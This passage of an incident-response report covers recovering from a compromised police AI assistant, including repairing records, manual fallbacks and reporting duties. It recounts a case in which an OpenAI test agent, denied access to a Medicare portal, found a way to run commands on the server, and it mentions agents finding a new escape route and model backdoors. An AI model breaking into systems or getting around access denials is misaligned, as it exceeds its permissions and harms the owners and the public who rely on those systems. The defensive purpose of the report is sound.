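Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers' tools to run into decoys because, for now, the tools favour speed over stealth. The force could therefore add a few invented people to its gang file and set an alarm for any search that opens their records.

### Finding the altered records

An append-only change history is the best starting point for repairs. When someone edits a record, the database adds the new value, the time and the login, and never overwrites the old value. Investigators can list every change the assistant made since the earliest date the attacker could have got in. If the assistant made all of the force's 200 daily changes, a week of possible access would leave 1,400 changes to check. At five minutes each, that is about 117 hours, or a week's work for three people.

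Staff repair a record by adding another entry that restores the correct value. The false entry stays in the history because a court may later need to know what an officer's screen showed at the time of an arrest.

An attacker with administrator access may have changed records without leaving an entry in the change history. Comparing the database with a backup made before the compromise can reveal these changes. Most differences will come from officers' normal work and have matching entries in the history. Any difference without a matching entry needs investigation. The comparison also reveals deleted warrants, which nobody would otherwise think to look for.

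Records must be restored from a backup made before the attack. One of the break-ins during Anthropic's tests went unnoticed for about three months, so a police force that keeps backups for only 30 days could find that every copy contains the false entries. Some backups should also be kept offline, where an intruder can't reach them.

Restoring the whole backup would be quicker than repairing individual records, but it would undo genuine changes made since the backup. If a court withdrew a warrant on Wednesday, restoring Monday's backup would make the warrant active again, and an officer could arrest someone because of it. A full restore makes sense only when an attacker has damaged so much that re-entering the genuine changes is less work than finding the false ones.

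The force has to ask the agency that entered a record to check it against the original, because neither the history nor the backup can show whether the record is true. For a warrant, the original is the court's copy. Staff should take the agency's phone number from a separate directory, since the attacker may have changed the number in the record. They should start with warrants and warnings about violence, and mark each unchecked record as under review so that officers know not to rely on it.

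The force also has to correct any copies of the altered records. A false warrant may have reached NCIC, a neighbouring force and the assistant's search index before anyone noticed it, and repairing the local record doesn't correct those copies. Nobody has confirmed that an attacker altered NCIC in the November breach, but if one did, agencies across the country would have to check their copies too.

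### Working without the assistant

If the attacker could only read records, officers can go back to searching by hand. If each search takes three minutes longer that way, 10,000 searches a day would add 500 hours of work, or 15 minutes per officer, which the force could tolerate for a few weeks.

If the attacker may have changed records, officers can't rely on the ordinary search either. They then need to confirm every match by phone through a records clerk, as they would an NCIC hit. If there is no match, the officer should approach the car as if nothing were known about the driver, because the attacker may have deleted a warrant. Officers should note the time, name and reason for each check on paper, so staff can add the check to the log later.

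Clerks couldn't check everything this way. At five minutes a call, 10,000 checks would occupy about 104 clerks for a full eight-hour shift. If the force limits the calls to arrests and roadside matches, and there are 100 of these a day, the calls would take a little over eight hours in total, though the force would still need somebody on every shift.

### Bringing the assistant back

The force should first find out how the attacker got in. OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026 after blocking the escape route it knew about, and agents found another the next day.

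Staff should restart the assistant on new machines, with new credentials and a search index rebuilt from the repaired records. The hostile tip has to stay in the case file as evidence, but the gateway can keep the assistant from reading it. If staff suspect a model backdoor, they also need a different model, since the same weights would have the same backdoor.

Testers can then repeat the attack on invented records. If the attack fails, 20 officers get read-only search, as in a staged update, and a reviewer reads every log entry they produce. The other officers regain access next, followed by the tip line. The power to edit records is restored last, if at all.

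According to the California Department of Justice, the CJIS rules also require that staff involved in an incident receive training within 30 days and that the agency scan its systems for missing security updates.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had not connected the agent to any of its systems, so this was not a hijacked assistant. But the break-in is unusually well documented and shows how long a response can take.

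The site gave researchers access to aggregate statistics and held no individual patient data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, puts the break-in at about 4 to 5 am on 19 June. Other accounts say 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. When the site denied it access to some information, the agent found a way, without an account or password, to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page.

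The agent read some of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file, which means it could write to the server as well as read from it. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. Accounts differ on what else it tried. According to the timeline, it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the contact with that institute and two other public bodies as "entirely normal".

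OpenAI recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face break-in. It didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, and said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI sent its email to a public address for security tips at 2:42 am, and the agency's staff began to deal with it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline at 6 pm that day, about half an hour after telling the Australian Signals Directorate. The prime minister's office heard four days later.

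The agent doesn't seem to have stayed in the system. If a thief had stayed in the fictional force's database for as long, at 200 records an hour, the delays would have cost this much:

| Stage | Days | Records |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's discovery | 54 | 259,200 |
| From discovery to the email | 29 | 139,200 |
| From the email to taking the site offline | 5 | 24,000 |
| Total | 88 | 422,400 |

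Finding the break-in took longest, and Services Australia hadn't found it itself. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the break-in might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

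Kwon apologised at the hearing, as OpenAI had already done in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff wrote to their technical counterparts because they had thought of the breach as a technical matter. OpenAI now gives notice before it fully understands an incident, and it told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

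On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), was only that the government "consider" mandatory reports with a time limit. In The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, however, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, presented mandatory reporting as settled. He also promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and legislation in 2027.

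The length of the reporting period is still undecided, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The full review is still unpublished, and Albanese gave national security as the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

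### When to report an incident

The CJIS policy already rules out OpenAI's original approach. The California Department of Justice's summary of version 6.1 says notification should happen immediately, "not after confirmation". Version 6.1 appears to drop "if confirmed" from the duty to notify the state's systems officer, or an equivalent official, and the FBI's information security officer. The policy uses "incident" for unauthorised actions as well as unauthorised access, so an address search that no officer requested should count, even though the login was valid.

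If Services Australia had been under this rule, it would have had to pass on the warning when staff read the email on 11 September, four days before they confirmed the flaw. A police contractor that spent four weeks validating the facts would also break the rule. But the policy covers people who handle criminal justice information or support the systems that hold it, so it probably wouldn't bind a developer whose test agent broke in from outside. Australia's planned law would fill that gap.

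Immediate reporting will produce false alarms, and the first report will be incomplete. It can be a few lines on what staff noticed, when, and what they have shut off, with updates to follow. The force's contract should require the supplier to report the same way, and should give the supplier a phone number that is staffed at night.

Agencies can miss legal deadlines for reporting a breach. Auditors found that between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

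### What an exercise should measure

Infosecurity Magazine reports that most cybersecurity staff don't know how quickly they could stop an attack on their AI systems, according to a survey by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security managers. An exercise on a copy of the system, with invented records, would give the fictional force its own figures:

| What to measure | How to measure it |
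|---|---|
| Time from alert to decision | Raise the alert at 3 am on a Sunday without warning the staff on duty |
| Time to revoke access | Try copied tokens from another computer until none of them works |
| Evidence saved | Ask for the text the model was processing when it stopped |
| Share of changed records recovered | Plant 100 false changes and count the correct repairs |
| Genuine changes lost | Count the real updates that the repairs undid |
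| Time to trace the output | Ask for the name of everyone who received an affected answer |
| Time to report | Note when the state's systems officer receives the first notice |
| Work without the assistant | Switch it off for a shift and count the urgent checks that officers complete |

The two measures of record repair should be considered together, because a team could undo all 100 planted changes by restoring an old backup but lose a week of legitimate work.

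Even if the team finds all 100 planted changes, the true share it misses could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, about 25 of the 840 false changes that one session could make in a week would remain in the database. The planted changes should therefore include the most dangerous kinds, such as a deleted warrant and a false warning that a driver is armed. The force should investigate each planted change the team misses instead of only recording the percentage.
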